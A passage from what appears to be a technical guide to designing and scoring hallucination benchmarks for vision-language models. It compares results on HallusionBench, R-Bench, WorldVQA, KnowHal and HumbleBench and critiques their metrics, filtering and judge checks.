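That 6.1-point difference is larger than many reported improvements. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that proposed ways to reduce hallucination in this model, and five reported a smaller gain on the adversarial set. The six papers' scores for the unmodified model ranged from 73.5 to 82.1. None of the papers explained how the researchers read the answers, so we can't tell from them whether this mistake contributed to the spread. Numerical precision, wording and other settings could also have caused it. A gain over a baseline from the same study is still informative if the researchers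 read both sets of answers in the same way, but comparisons between studies are unreliable.

Searching the written answer for the word "yes" or "no" avoids this error but can cause others. When Jayakumar and Thilak did this with InstructBLIP, their program picked up the wrong part of the text, and F1 was 66.67 on all three sets. That score is a reason to suspect that the model is answering "yes" to everything, or that the program is reading every answer as "yes". They recommend taking the right versions of "yes" and "no" from each model's vocabulary and saving every answer so that others can score it again.

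### Asking the same question about two images

A model that always gives the same answer gets some credit on a balanced yes/no test, but pairing the questions can remove it. *Mask What Matters* describes how MME, an established yes/no benchmark, asks two questions about each image and has a stricter score that counts the image only if both answers are right. If one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets zero on that score.

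HallusionBench changes the image and keeps the question. Guan and colleagues collected 165 images and had people edit them to make 181 more, by flipping, masking or recolouring them or by changing objects and text. They wrote 1,129 yes/no questions by hand, many about charts, maps, geometry and optical illusions. On one map they swapped Delaware and Arizona, and GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were in its usual place. A model can answer the question about the original map from memorised geography, but it has to read the edited map to answer correctly.

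Some questions also come with no image. Guan and colleagues count it as correct for the model to say that it is uncertain only on these questions.

They calculate the two stricter scores like this:

- Question pair accuracy = questions answered correctly for every version of the image / all questions
- Figure accuracy = images for which every answer is correct / all images

If a question has two versions, guessing by coin flip gets both right 25% of the time. If it has three, guessing gets all of them right 12.5% of the time. In the tests, random guessing had a question pair accuracy of 15.6%.

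GPT-4V, the best of the 15 models, answered 67.6% of the individual questions correctly, but its question pair accuracy was 31.4%. On the hard questions, which are about edited images, it scored 38.4%, no better than guessing (39.1%). LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.1% of the questions correctly, and its question pair accuracy was 9.4%, well below chance. A strong bias toward one answer lowers pair accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer for both versions of an image always gets one wrong if the edit changes the correct answer. LLaVA-1.5 was biased toward "yes". The share of questions it answered "yes" was 27 percentage points higher than the share for which "yes" was correct.

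People judged those answers. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge most models, and by that method GPT-4V's question pair accuracy was 28.8%, which is the figure to compare with the others. Claude 3 came second with 21.8%, although according to the paper's abstract every model except GPT-4V scored below 16%.

The pairs are also meant to show why a model failed. If a model answers correctly for the original image and repeats that answer for the edited one, Guan and colleagues conclude that it relied on what it already knew, and call this a language hallucination. They class most other mistakes about images as visual illusions, meaning that the model misread the picture. For GPT-4V, 22% of failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions and the rest were mixed or unclear. But a model that fails to notice a small edit will also repeat its first answer, and the method would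 attribute that to prior knowledge, so these percentages are best treated as rough.

### Attributes

A question can also be about a property that an object in the image doesn't have. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extends POPE to such questions about colours, materials and shapes. In its hardest set, the wrong attribute comes from another object in the same image. For the café photograph, where the bicycle is blue, the question could be whether the table is blue. A model that detects something blue but doesn't link the colour to the bicycle is likely to answer "yes".

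All three models that Pham and Schott tested had their lowest or nearly lowest overall accuracy on this set. InstructBLIP correctly answered 74.3% of the questions about objects and 64.1% of those about attributes, and LLaVA (here the newer LLaVA-1.5) correctly answered 75.1% and 64.8%.

The bias towards "yes" largely disappeared for questions about attributes. In the random set, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about objects but only 45% of those about attributes. Because the share of "yes" answers can differ this much between types of question, testers should report it for each type separately.

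Wrong attributes are harder to choose automatically than absent objects, because an object can have several attributes at once. Pham and Schott kept to attributes that usually exclude each other, but one of their examples is a fence labelled both metal and iron. Asked whether the fence was iron, the model answered "no" and said that it was made of metal. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, though the model had recognised the material well enough to rule out wood.

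### Relations

Relations are harder again, since a missing label is weak evidence that a relation doesn't hold. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, dealt with this by generating many questions and having people throw out the bad ones. Their benchmark, R-Bench, uses images from nocaps, a captioning collection that models rarely train on. They made the questions in four steps:

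1. A program extracted relations from MSCOCO captions in the form subject, relation, object, such as "cat, on, table".
2. It did the same for the captions of each nocaps image and looked for MSCOCO relations that matched in two of the three parts. For an image with a cat under a table, "cat, on, table" would match.
3. A language model, Llama 2, received the image's captions and these near matches and wrote yes/no questions.
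4. People removed questions that contained errors, weren't about relations, or had an answer that was wrong or impossible to determine.

The second step serves the same purpose as POPE's adversarial rule, because it supplies relations that are common in captions and close to the truth. The fourth step took about two weeks and removed more than half of the questions as faulty, leaving 11,651 of 24,897.

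Wu and colleagues also wrote POPE-style questions about the objects in these relation questions, so they could compare the two kinds. The false positive rates in this table are derived from their results on balanced samples.

| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, relations | False positive rate, objects | False positive rate, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3% | 71.2% | about 41% | about 55% |
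| Qwen-VL | 86.6% | 79.2% | about 6% | about 27% |

The other two models they tested, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, were also less accurate on relations. Wu and colleagues blame the training data, in which a few relations are very common and most are rare. They also found that frequent pairings encourage mistakes, whether of two relations, a subject and a relation, or a relation and an object. For example, a model shown a person next to a bicycle might report that the person is riding it.

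A second part of R-Bench draws coloured boxes or outlines around two objects and asks how they are related. Accuracy there was only 52–60%, close to guessing. In a separate check, the same models correctly named the object in a coloured box only 71–76% of the time. If the chance is the same for each box, they would identify both objects in only 50–58% of cases. Wu and colleagues note that this check undercounts correct answers because it rejects synonyms such as "bike" for "bicycle". Even so, trouble with the boxes could explain much of the low accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the models understood almost nothing about relations between particular objects.

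*Reefknot* (2024) is a larger alternative, with nearly 22,000 questions about 11,084 images. It has multiple-choice and open questions as well as yes/no ones, and separates relations visible in the image from those that a model has to infer. However, its relations come from Visual Genome, which many developers have used for training.

### Results for recent models

The order of difficulty that these older tests suggest still holds for much newer models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports separate hallucination rates for the existence of objects, their attributes and their relations. All seven versions of GPT-5 and Gemini in its results, four of which are shown here, did worst on relations and best on existence.

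| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |

The newer version of each model is hardly better than the older one. These rates can't be compared with the false positive rates from POPE to measure progress since 2023, because the questions and scoring methods are different.

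Paired images also remain difficult for models. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs made with image generators. In each pair, one picture is ordinary and the other breaks an everyday expectation, for example a hand with five fingers and a hand with six. The pairs cover counting, attributes and relations, and each model answers the same question about both pictures.

| Model | Yes/no: ordinary | Yes/no: odd | Multiple choice: ordinary | Multiple choice: odd |
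|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0% | 75.9% | 95.6% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% |

Chen and Hu's team does not report how often models answered both halves of a pair correctly, but a possible range can be calculated from the table. GPT-5.4 got both halves right in between 57% and 64% of the yes/no pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in between 78% and 88%.

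The yes/no results have a weakness because the question in the published examples describes the ordinary version, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the odd one, so a model biased towards "yes" would show the same gap as one that answers from expectation rather than from the picture. A bias towards "no" would hide the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the other models on ordinary pictures.

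The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and every model did worse on them when the pictures were odd. When GPT-5.4 chose a wrong option for an odd picture, it chose the one that matched ordinary expectations 73% of the time, compared with a third of the time if it had been choosing at random among the three wrong options. Counting was especially hard. GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 90% of the ordinary counting pictures and 48% of the odd ones.

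## Writing questions about facts the image calls to mind

A model can recognize a bird in an image and still get its name wrong. In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) show models a photograph of a chestnut shortwing and ask what bird it is. If a model calls it a robin, comparing the answer with a list of objects in the image won't reveal the mistake, because the image does contain a bird.

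These questions usually ask for a free-form answer instead of a "yes" or "no". This removes the bias towards "yes", and a model that guesses blindly is rarely right. But a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a person or a program has to judge each response.

### Recognition and recall

*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 multimodal models on about 2,000 short factual questions in Chinese and English. Its sample questions require quite different abilities. "What is the building in this picture?" requires the model only to name the building. "Who is the director of this movie?" requires it to recognise a film and then recall a fact about it. Another question, about an arithmetic problem printed in the image, requires reading and calculation but no knowledge of the thing shown. If a model names the wrong director, the tester can't tell whether it failed to recognise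 the film or never learned who directed it.

One remedy is to test a model's visual and language abilities separately, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *VisualSimpleQA* to do. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, which answered just over 60% of the questions correctly and just over 30% of those in a harder subset.

A benchmark builder can get a similar separation by adding two questions to each item. Suppose a model is shown the café photograph and gives the wrong opening year for the building in the background. The builder can then ask what the building is and, in a separate question without the image, when the Louvre pyramid opened. If the model gets only the date right, it failed to recognize the building. If it gets only the name right, it lacks the fact. If it gets both right, it failed to combine the two when answering the original question.

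The other remedy is to ask only for names. Zhou and colleagues did this, excluding questions that require arithmetic, reading text or knowing a second fact about the thing shown.

### Building WorldVQA

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published WorldVQA in January 2026. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories: nature, geography, culture, objects, transport, entertainment, brands, sports and people. The team built it in these steps:

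1. Ten annotators chose things to ask about from the company's internal word lists, deliberately mixing famous and obscure ones. They found images on the web and wrote the questions. They rejected images with labels, watermarks or other text that would give away the answer, and images that could reasonably support a different answer.
2. They kept subjects specific to China below half of each category, and 36% overall. Where a category had too few international subjects, they used GPT and Kimi to suggest more.
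3. A program compared each image with those in LAION and in Common Crawl, another huge web collection. It discarded any image with a similarity above 0.95 to one of theirs, and the team replaced these with screenshots from videos.
4. Five leading models answered all the questions, and the team used the results to remove many of the easy ones.
5. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each image was clear and supported only the recorded answer. Separately, a person who didn't know the recorded answer tried to answer the question, and the team reviewed any item where the two answers differed.

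The third step makes it less likely that a model has memorised a particular picture with its caption. It is hard to say how many copies the step missed. The same cutoff missed most altered copies in the trial by Ramos and colleagues, but that trial compared images with CLIP, while Zhou and colleagues used a method designed to detect copies. The video screenshots could also be in some models' training data. Training can still include other photographs of the same subject, and it should, because a model can only name a chestnut shortwing if it has learned what one looks like.

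Two of the choices could favour particular models. Moonshot took the subjects from its own word lists, which may overlap with what it covered when training Kimi. Gemini 3 Pro checked the images, and a model is probably more likely to approve a picture of something it recognises. Models from Moonshot and Google took the top two places in the first results. They may simply have been the best models, but a builder can avoid the doubt by checking images with a model that is not in the ranking.

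### How specific an answer has to be

If the image shows a Bichon Frise, WorldVQA counts "dog" as wrong. Without this rule, a model could answer "dog" to every question about a dog and get full marks. The instructions ask models to give as much detail as possible, so the requirement is at least partly stated.

The required level of detail still varies from question to question. The recorded answer for one flower is "Freesia", a genus, while the answer for the shortwing is a species. Some questions specify the level of detail, such as one that asks for the "exact name and model number" of a phone (an iPhone 17 Pro). "What bird is in the picture?" does not specify it, so "a shortwing" is a true answer to the question as written.

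When a question tests whether a model knows a dog's breed, "dog" is a wrong answer but not a hallucination, because it is true and the image supports it. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless treat the share of wrong answers among those a model attempts as a sign of how prone it is to hallucinate, and "dog" raises that share as much as a wrong breed such as "Maltese" does. They report that models often answer with general words such as "flower" in the nature and culture categories, but they give no rate. Error rates on WorldVQA are therefore higher than hallucination rates by an unknown amount.

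The rule is more lenient with answers that are too specific, which count as correct if they don't contradict the recorded answer. Zhou and colleagues give the judging program an example in which the recorded answer is "High winds" and the model's answer is that the picture most likely shows a tornado or a powerful hurricane. The program should accept this because a tornado is a kind of high wind. But the program isn't given the picture, so it can't check whether the model invented the tornado.

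Together, these rules encourage guessing. A model that can identify the animal only as a dog gets no credit for that answer, but it might get a point by naming a breed at random. A hallucination benchmark would do better to record four outcomes: correct, true but too general, false, and declined. Answering "dog" would then lower a model's accuracy without raising its hallucination rate.

### Removing questions that models get right

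Zhou and colleagues removed every question that all five of their test models answered correctly, then sorted the rest into easy, medium and hard. One or two models got each medium question right, and none got the hard ones right. The paper defines easy questions as those that more than three models got right, which omits questions that exactly three got right, so the intended cutoff is presumably three or more. The researchers then discarded some of the easy questions at random, leaving a benchmark that is 31% easy, 41% medium and 28% hard.

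They say they wanted to leave room for improvement, not to trap particular models, since a benchmark on which every model scores 95% can't separate them. People also reviewed all the hard questions a second time. The team then compared difficulty with how common each subject's name is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of web images and text. The easy subjects were mostly common and the harder ones tended to be rarer, as expected if the models failed because they lacked the knowledge. But a trend across many questions doesn't rule out that some are hard because the recorded answer is wrong. Such errors would collect among the hard questions, because even a model that gives the right answer would be marked wrong.

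The filter also largely determined how hard the benchmark looks. If three or four of the five models got each easy question right, and one or two got each medium question right, their average score on the finished set had to be between 27% and 41%. Question selection therefore partly explains the paper's finding that no model reached 50%, as it does the high error rates on DASH-B. The filter also makes overconfidence look worse than it would on unfiltered questions.

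Filtering can also distort the ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, and each of the five models used for filtering gets 500 right, including the same 300. A sixth model, not used for filtering, also gets 500 right, but only 270 of those 300. After the builder removes the 300, each of the five has 200 correct answers out of 700 (29%), while the sixth has 230 (33%) and wrongly appears better. Zhou and colleagues describe their five only as frontier models, so readers can't tell which scores the filtering affected. A builder who filters should name the models used and also publish scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions.

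### Scoring answers and refusals

For each answer, a judging program decides whether it is correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's B" counts as incorrect if B is wrong. The team then calculates three scores:

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- Correct given attempted = correct answers / questions the model attempted
- F-score = the harmonic mean of these two

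The paper describes the F-score as combining correct given attempted with the share of questions attempted, but its published scores match the formula above.

GPT-5.1 answered 24.5% of the questions correctly and 59.2% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 16.3%. It therefore attempted 83.7% of the questions and got 29.3% of those right (24.5 / 83.7). The harmonic mean of 24.5 and 29.3 is 26.7. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a cautious strategy of answering only when certain, but the model was not very cautious, since it got about seven of every ten attempted questions wrong.

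The table gives the results per 1,000 questions for six of the 16 models. "Incorrect" includes answers that were true but too general.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 474 | 520 | 6 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 463 | 516 | 21 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 368 | 598 | 34 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 666 | 54 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 245 | 592 | 163 | 26.7 |
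| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 | 765 | 0 | 23.5 |

GPT-5.2 answers 35 more questions correctly than GPT-5.1 and 74 more incorrectly. It has higher accuracy and a higher F-score, but someone who would rather have no answer than a false one might prefer GPT-5.1.

The F-score is meant to penalise both excessive refusal and reckless guessing, but its penalty for guessing is small. It equals accuracy / (1 − half the share of questions not attempted), so a model can raise it by guessing whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. For GPT-5.1, that threshold is about 13%. If it had guessed on all 163 questions it declined and got 25 right, its F-score would have risen from 26.7 to 27.0, and it would have given 138 more wrong answers.

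The judging program was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The team checked 160 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 157 (98.1%). Because the sample is small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 5%. Disagreement at that rate would hardly affect the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but Gemini's 1.1-point lead over Kimi K2.5 is too small to show which model is better.

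The overall scores leave out the 500 questions about people. Many commercial models refuse to identify people from photographs for privacy reasons, so counting their refusals would have measured company policy as well as knowledge. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* gives scores for the six models that answered enough of these questions, all open-weight. Kimi K2.5 had the highest F-score, 50.9, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B with 26.2. The public release of *WorldVQA* also omits this category because of copyright concerns, which leaves 3,000 questions.

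### Later scores

Several AI companies have since published WorldVQA scores for newer models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* reports results for its own model and three competitors. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports scores on a version called "ForceAnswer", a name that suggests models had to give an answer. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports results for models that could search for images while answering.

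| Model | ByteDance Seed | Kimi, "ForceAnswer" | StepFun, with image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | | 56.7% | |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 53.0% | | |
| Kimi K3 | | 51.0% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 41.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 39.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.9% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.6% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | | | 56.0% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | | | 58.1% |

By July 2026, the best models were scoring above 50% without image search, and in Moonshot's own report, a competitor's model scored higher than Kimi K3. Scores have improved modestly since January, as far as one can compare results from different laboratories.

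GPT-5.5 has three different scores on nominally the same test, which shows how much the setup matters. Forcing it to answer may explain some of the four-point gap between the first two, because a few of its guesses would be right, but the laboratories may also have used different settings. The third score is much higher, but it was obtained with image search, which lets a model look up a bird it has never learned to recognise. This may be closer to how people will use the model, but it no longer tests what the model itself knows. StepFun says it designed Step 3.7 Flash to make up for its limited stored knowledge with this kind of search.

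ByteDance Seed published results for seven models on both SimpleVQA and WorldVQA alongside its earlier Seed2.0 models. Scores ran from 54.1% to 71.4% on SimpleVQA and from 26.3% to 49.9% on WorldVQA. The two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, except that two models only 0.1 points apart on WorldVQA swapped places. Asking only for names, as WorldVQA does, therefore seems to add little when choosing between models, but it means a wrong answer has fewer possible causes.

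### True and false premises in KnowHal

WorldVQA can't show how a model's knowledge of a subject compares with its ability to see it, because it asks only one kind of question. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *KnowHal*, published in August 2026, ask eight questions about each of 1,800 images, or 14,400 in total. The questions cover four areas:

- Entity questions ask what the main subject is.
- Attribute questions ask about a visible property, such as its colour or shape.
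- Relation questions ask how it relates to something else in the image.
- Knowledge questions ask for a fact about it that isn't visible, taken from Wikipedia.

Each area has a positive question, which has a correct answer, and a negative question, which contains a false assumption that the model should reject. Negative questions in POPE instead ask whether an absent object is present. For the café photograph, a positive knowledge question might ask when the building in the background opened. A negative one might ask when the obelisk in the background was built, although there is no obelisk.

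The team chose visually distinctive subjects from ten fields, such as sport and art. A language model suggested things that often appear with each subject, and the team searched Google Images for the two together. CLIP removed images that didn't match the search, and people chose from the rest. Programs then drafted the questions. To make the negative ones, they replaced an attribute with a similar but wrong one, substituted a related object that wasn't there, changed a spatial relation or invented an action. Three annotators reviewed the results. Relation questions are multiple-choice because there are often several valid ways to describe a relation. The others are open-ended.

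All 14 models the team tested did worse on negative questions than on positive ones, and all scored lowest on knowledge for both kinds of question. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Positive, all | Positive, knowledge | Negative, all | Negative, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86.6% | 79.2% | 49.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.9% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 35.6% |
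| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 60.4% | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 43.3% | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 27.8% | 21.1% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer of the two OpenAI models, answers considerably more positive questions correctly than GPT-5.2 but is worse at rejecting false assumptions. Qwen3-VL-32B answers fewer positive questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol but rejects nearly twice as many false assumptions. A benchmark with only positive questions would have ranked the last two models almost level.

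The entity and knowledge questions are about the same subjects, so comparing their scores also helps separate recognition from recall. GPT-5.2 named 59.9% of the subjects and answered 43.3% of the positive knowledge questions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview named 92.6% and answered 79.2%. If a model can recall a fact only about a subject it recognises, GPT-5.2 lost about 40 points through failed recognition and 17 through failed recall, while Gemini lost 7 and 13. Most of the gap between them on knowledge questions would then come from recognition. This estimate is rough because a model can sometimes guess a fact without naming the subject, and results for each image would improve it.

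GPT-4o-mini judged the open answers to negative questions. The team checked 300 of its decisions by hand, all on answers from one model, Doubao-Seed-2-Mini, and agreed with 94.3% of them. They agreed on 96 out of 100 for attributes and 95 out of 100 for knowledge, but the knowledge figure is weaker evidence. The judge marked only 16.2% of Doubao's answers to negative knowledge questions correct, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would also have matched most of the human decisions. Benchmark builders who check a judge should report its rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

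Larger models generally did better, but not always. The paper's figures for InternVL3.5 on negative questions fall from 34.6% for the version with 4 billion parameters to 33.3% for 8 billion and 31.2% for 14 billion, although the paper describes a consistent improvement with size.

Li and Tan's team also combine the two accuracies in a Hallucination Proneness Score, for which lower is better:

HPS = (1 − negative accuracy / positive accuracy) × 100%

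For GPT-5.6 Sol this is 1 − 30.6 / 73.6, or 58.4%. Because the HPS is a ratio, a model can get a good score by doing badly on the positive questions. Kimi K2.5 had accuracies of 79.2% on positive and 41.8% on negative questions, and InternVL3.5-8B had 54.1% and 33.3%. Kimi did better on both, but its HPS is worse, at 47.2% compared with 38.4% for InternVL. The paper therefore reports both accuracies next to the HPS, and the accuracies are better for comparing models.

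## Writing questions that a model should decline

KnowHal's negative questions have no direct answer because they assume something false. A benchmark builder can also offer only wrong answer options, ask for something the image doesn't show, or withhold the image. The table gives an example of each for the café photograph.

| Design | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Every option is wrong | What is leaning against the table: an umbrella, a broom, a ladder, a skateboard, or none of the above? | None of the above |
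| False assumption | What colour is the cup on the table? | There is no cup |
| Missing information | Who owns the bicycle? | The picture doesn't show this |
| Missing or meaningless image | What animal is under the table? (sent with no image, or with random noise) | There is no usable image |

Questions that a model should decline test two abilities. Rejecting wrong options or a false assumption takes knowledge. For example, a model that identifies a bicycle in the image can rule out "umbrella". When the information or the image is missing, the model has to detect that it can't answer. Researchers often call both abstention, but some models do one well and the other badly.

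### When every option is wrong

Tong and colleagues built HumbleBench, a benchmark in which every question has four concrete options followed by "None of the above". For each of 4,500 images from the Panoptic Scene Graph dataset, they gave GPT-4-Turbo the labelled objects and relations, some captions and a short description of each object, and asked it to write about ten questions. They told it to make the wrong options plausible and to make "None of the above" the correct answer to one or two questions per image.

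The October 2026 version has 22,831 questions after manual checking, divided fairly evenly among objects, attributes and relations. "None of the above" is correct for 14.57% of them, or about 3,300.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how models handle these questions because there are so few of them. A model that never chose "None of the above" could score 85.4%, higher than any of the 27 tested models scored. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy, 77.26%, but it picked "None of the above" on only 51.78% of the questions where that was correct. Picking it on all of those questions would have raised its overall accuracy by seven points.

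Tong and colleagues therefore report several other measures. In the formulas below, rejecting means choosing "None of the above".

- Hit rate (H) = correct rejections / questions on which every concrete option is wrong
- False-rejection rate (F) = wrong rejections / questions that have a correct concrete option
- Humility score = (H + 1 − F) / 2
- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The humility score is the balanced accuracy of rejection, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of question even though one is nearly six times as common. A model scores 50% if it always rejects or never rejects.

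The last two measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The theory assumes that the model has an internal score for how badly the options fit, and rejects them when this score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores for the two kinds of question form bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, so a model with a d′ of zero can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The position of the threshold is c. A positive c means that the model tends not to reject, and a lower c means that it rejects more often.

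The next table gives results for eight of the models. The values of d′ and c follow from the published hit and false-rejection rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-rejection rate | Humility score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.3% | 51.8% | 4.7% | 73.6% | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 66.5% | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% | 73.8% | 1.72 | 0.80 |
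| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 74.1% | 47.4% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 1.49 | 0.81 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 73.5% | 43.5% | 4.2% | 69.6% | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 67.6% | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.2% | 32.3% | 3.2% | 64.6% | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Cambrian | 55.6% | 65.3% | 28.6% | 68.3% | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Cambrian, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has a higher humility score than Qwen2.5-VL but a much lower d′. Its z(H) is 0.39 and its z(F) is −0.56, a difference of about 0.96, while Qwen2.5-VL's are −0.46 and −1.85, a difference of 1.39. Cambrian correctly rejects twice as many of the questions with no right option because it rejects far more readily, but it also wrongly rejects 29% of the questions that have one. If Qwen2.5-VL kept its d′ and rejected as readily as Cambrian, the theory predicts a hit rate of 73%, a false-rejection rate of 22% and a humility score of about 76%.

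Tong and colleagues conclude that large and proprietary models have only a limited and inconsistent advantage in rejecting wrong options, noting that the hit rate of Qwen3-VL-235B is barely above that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL. But its false-rejection rate is half as high, so the same calculation gives it a d′ of 1.76, compared with 1.39 for the smaller model and level with the two Gemini models. It seems to distinguish the two kinds of question as well as the Gemini models do, but to reject options less readily. This conclusion assumes two equally wide bell curves, which nobody has checked for these models. The hit and false-rejection rates don't depend on that assumption, and they describe what a user would experience.

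The order of the options can distort all these measures. When Tong and colleagues shuffled the five options for the 20 open models, the average hit rate hardly changed, falling from 25.7% to 24.2%. But Ovis-2 tends to pick the last option and had been choosing "None of the above" partly for that reason. Its false-rejection rate fell from 12.8% to 2.3%. DeepSeek-VL2 tends to pick one of the first two options, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 36%. A benchmark builder who always puts "None of the above" last should also run a shuffled version.

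### Telling a model to be cautious

If a model fails to reject the listed options only because it is biased toward picking one, an instruction might help. Tong and colleagues prompted the 20 open models to be highly cautious and to choose "None of the above" whenever they were uncertain or the image did not clearly support an option.

| Average of 20 open models | Standard prompt | Cautious prompt |
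|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 60.6% |
| Hit rate | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| False-rejection rate | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Humility score | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| d′ | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| c | 1.27 | 0.86 |

With the prompt, the models rejected nearly twice as often and the humility score rose, but d′ did not rise. It fell by more than 0.1 for ten models and rose by more than 0.1 for only two. The prompt lowered the models' threshold for rejecting without making them better at telling when every option was wrong.

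Per 1,000 questions, the cautious prompt produced on average 17 more correct rejections and 57 fewer correct concrete answers. Wrong concrete answers, the hallucinations the prompt is meant to prevent, fell only from about 309 to 299 (counting a few answers that the scoring program couldn't read). Some models did better than average. For Qwen2.5-VL, wrong concrete answers fell from about 251 to 218, and its humility score rose to 68.4%, which eliminates Cambrian's lead. But for Molmo-D, the prompt nearly halved accuracy on questions with a correct concrete option, from 77% to 39%.

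The test is somewhat unfair to a model that follows instructions. The prompt tells the model to choose "None of the above" when it is unsure, but the scoring treats that choice as a claim that all four options are wrong. A model that is unsure whether the answer is "bench" or "chair" and follows the instruction loses a point if either is correct. Some of the extra false rejections may therefore come from following the prompt. A benchmark builder could separate the two meanings by adding a sixth option, such as "I can't tell from this image".

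### How people compare

Five people with university degrees answered 100 questions each, 50 of them ordinary HumbleBench questions. When none of the concrete options was correct, they rejected them all 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, the best model on the same questions. Their false-rejection rate was 7.6%. On questions with a correct concrete option, their accuracy was 68.1%, well below Gemini-2.5-Pro's 81.4%. Tong and colleagues conclude that people are better than models at rejecting wrong options, but not at recognising what is in the image.

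The human hit rate comes from five people answering eight such questions each. They got 27 of the 40 right, against the equivalent of 21 for Gemini-3-Flash. Half of each person's questions were shared with the other four, so the 40 answers cover fewer than 40 different questions. The averages for people and for Gemini-3-Flash both give a d′ of about 1.9, so the people may simply have been more willing to reject, but there are too few questions to be sure.

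The other 50 questions were a stress test in which "None of the above" was always right, because the researchers had replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. People chose "None of the above" 62.0% of the time. The open models averaged 24.3% on the same questions, though GLM-4.1V-Thinking reached 60.8%. The models had a slightly easier task because the researchers deleted the correct option from their version instead of replacing it, leaving one fewer wrong answer to rule out.

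### When the question can't be answered from the image

In open-ended questions, there is no "None of the above" to remind the model that it can decline. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, collected 12,158 questions of this kind about 2,334 images, most of them from MSCOCO and the rest from HaloQuest. They used four types, which they illustrate with a picture of elephants near water:

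- Context-dependent questions (3,122) need information from outside the image, such as why the elephants have gathered there.
- False-premise questions (2,623) assume something that the image contradicts, such as a blizzard.
- Subjective or philosophical questions (3,983) ask for an opinion, such as whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings.
- Vague questions (2,430) refer to something unclear, such as "the thing".

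Four multimodal models wrote the questions. Zhu and colleagues then gave the questions to those four and a fifth model, and kept only the ones that at least three of the five tried to answer. OpenAI's o1 checked that each remaining question fitted its type. o3-mini judged whether the tested models declined, counting indirect refusals such as "This is a complex question" as declining. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with the automatic judgements 91.4% of the time.

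On average, the 28 models declined 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often (55.3%) and QVQ-72B-Preview, a model of similar size, least often (7.4%). As with WorldVQA, the average is low partly because the filter removed the questions that leading models most readily declined.

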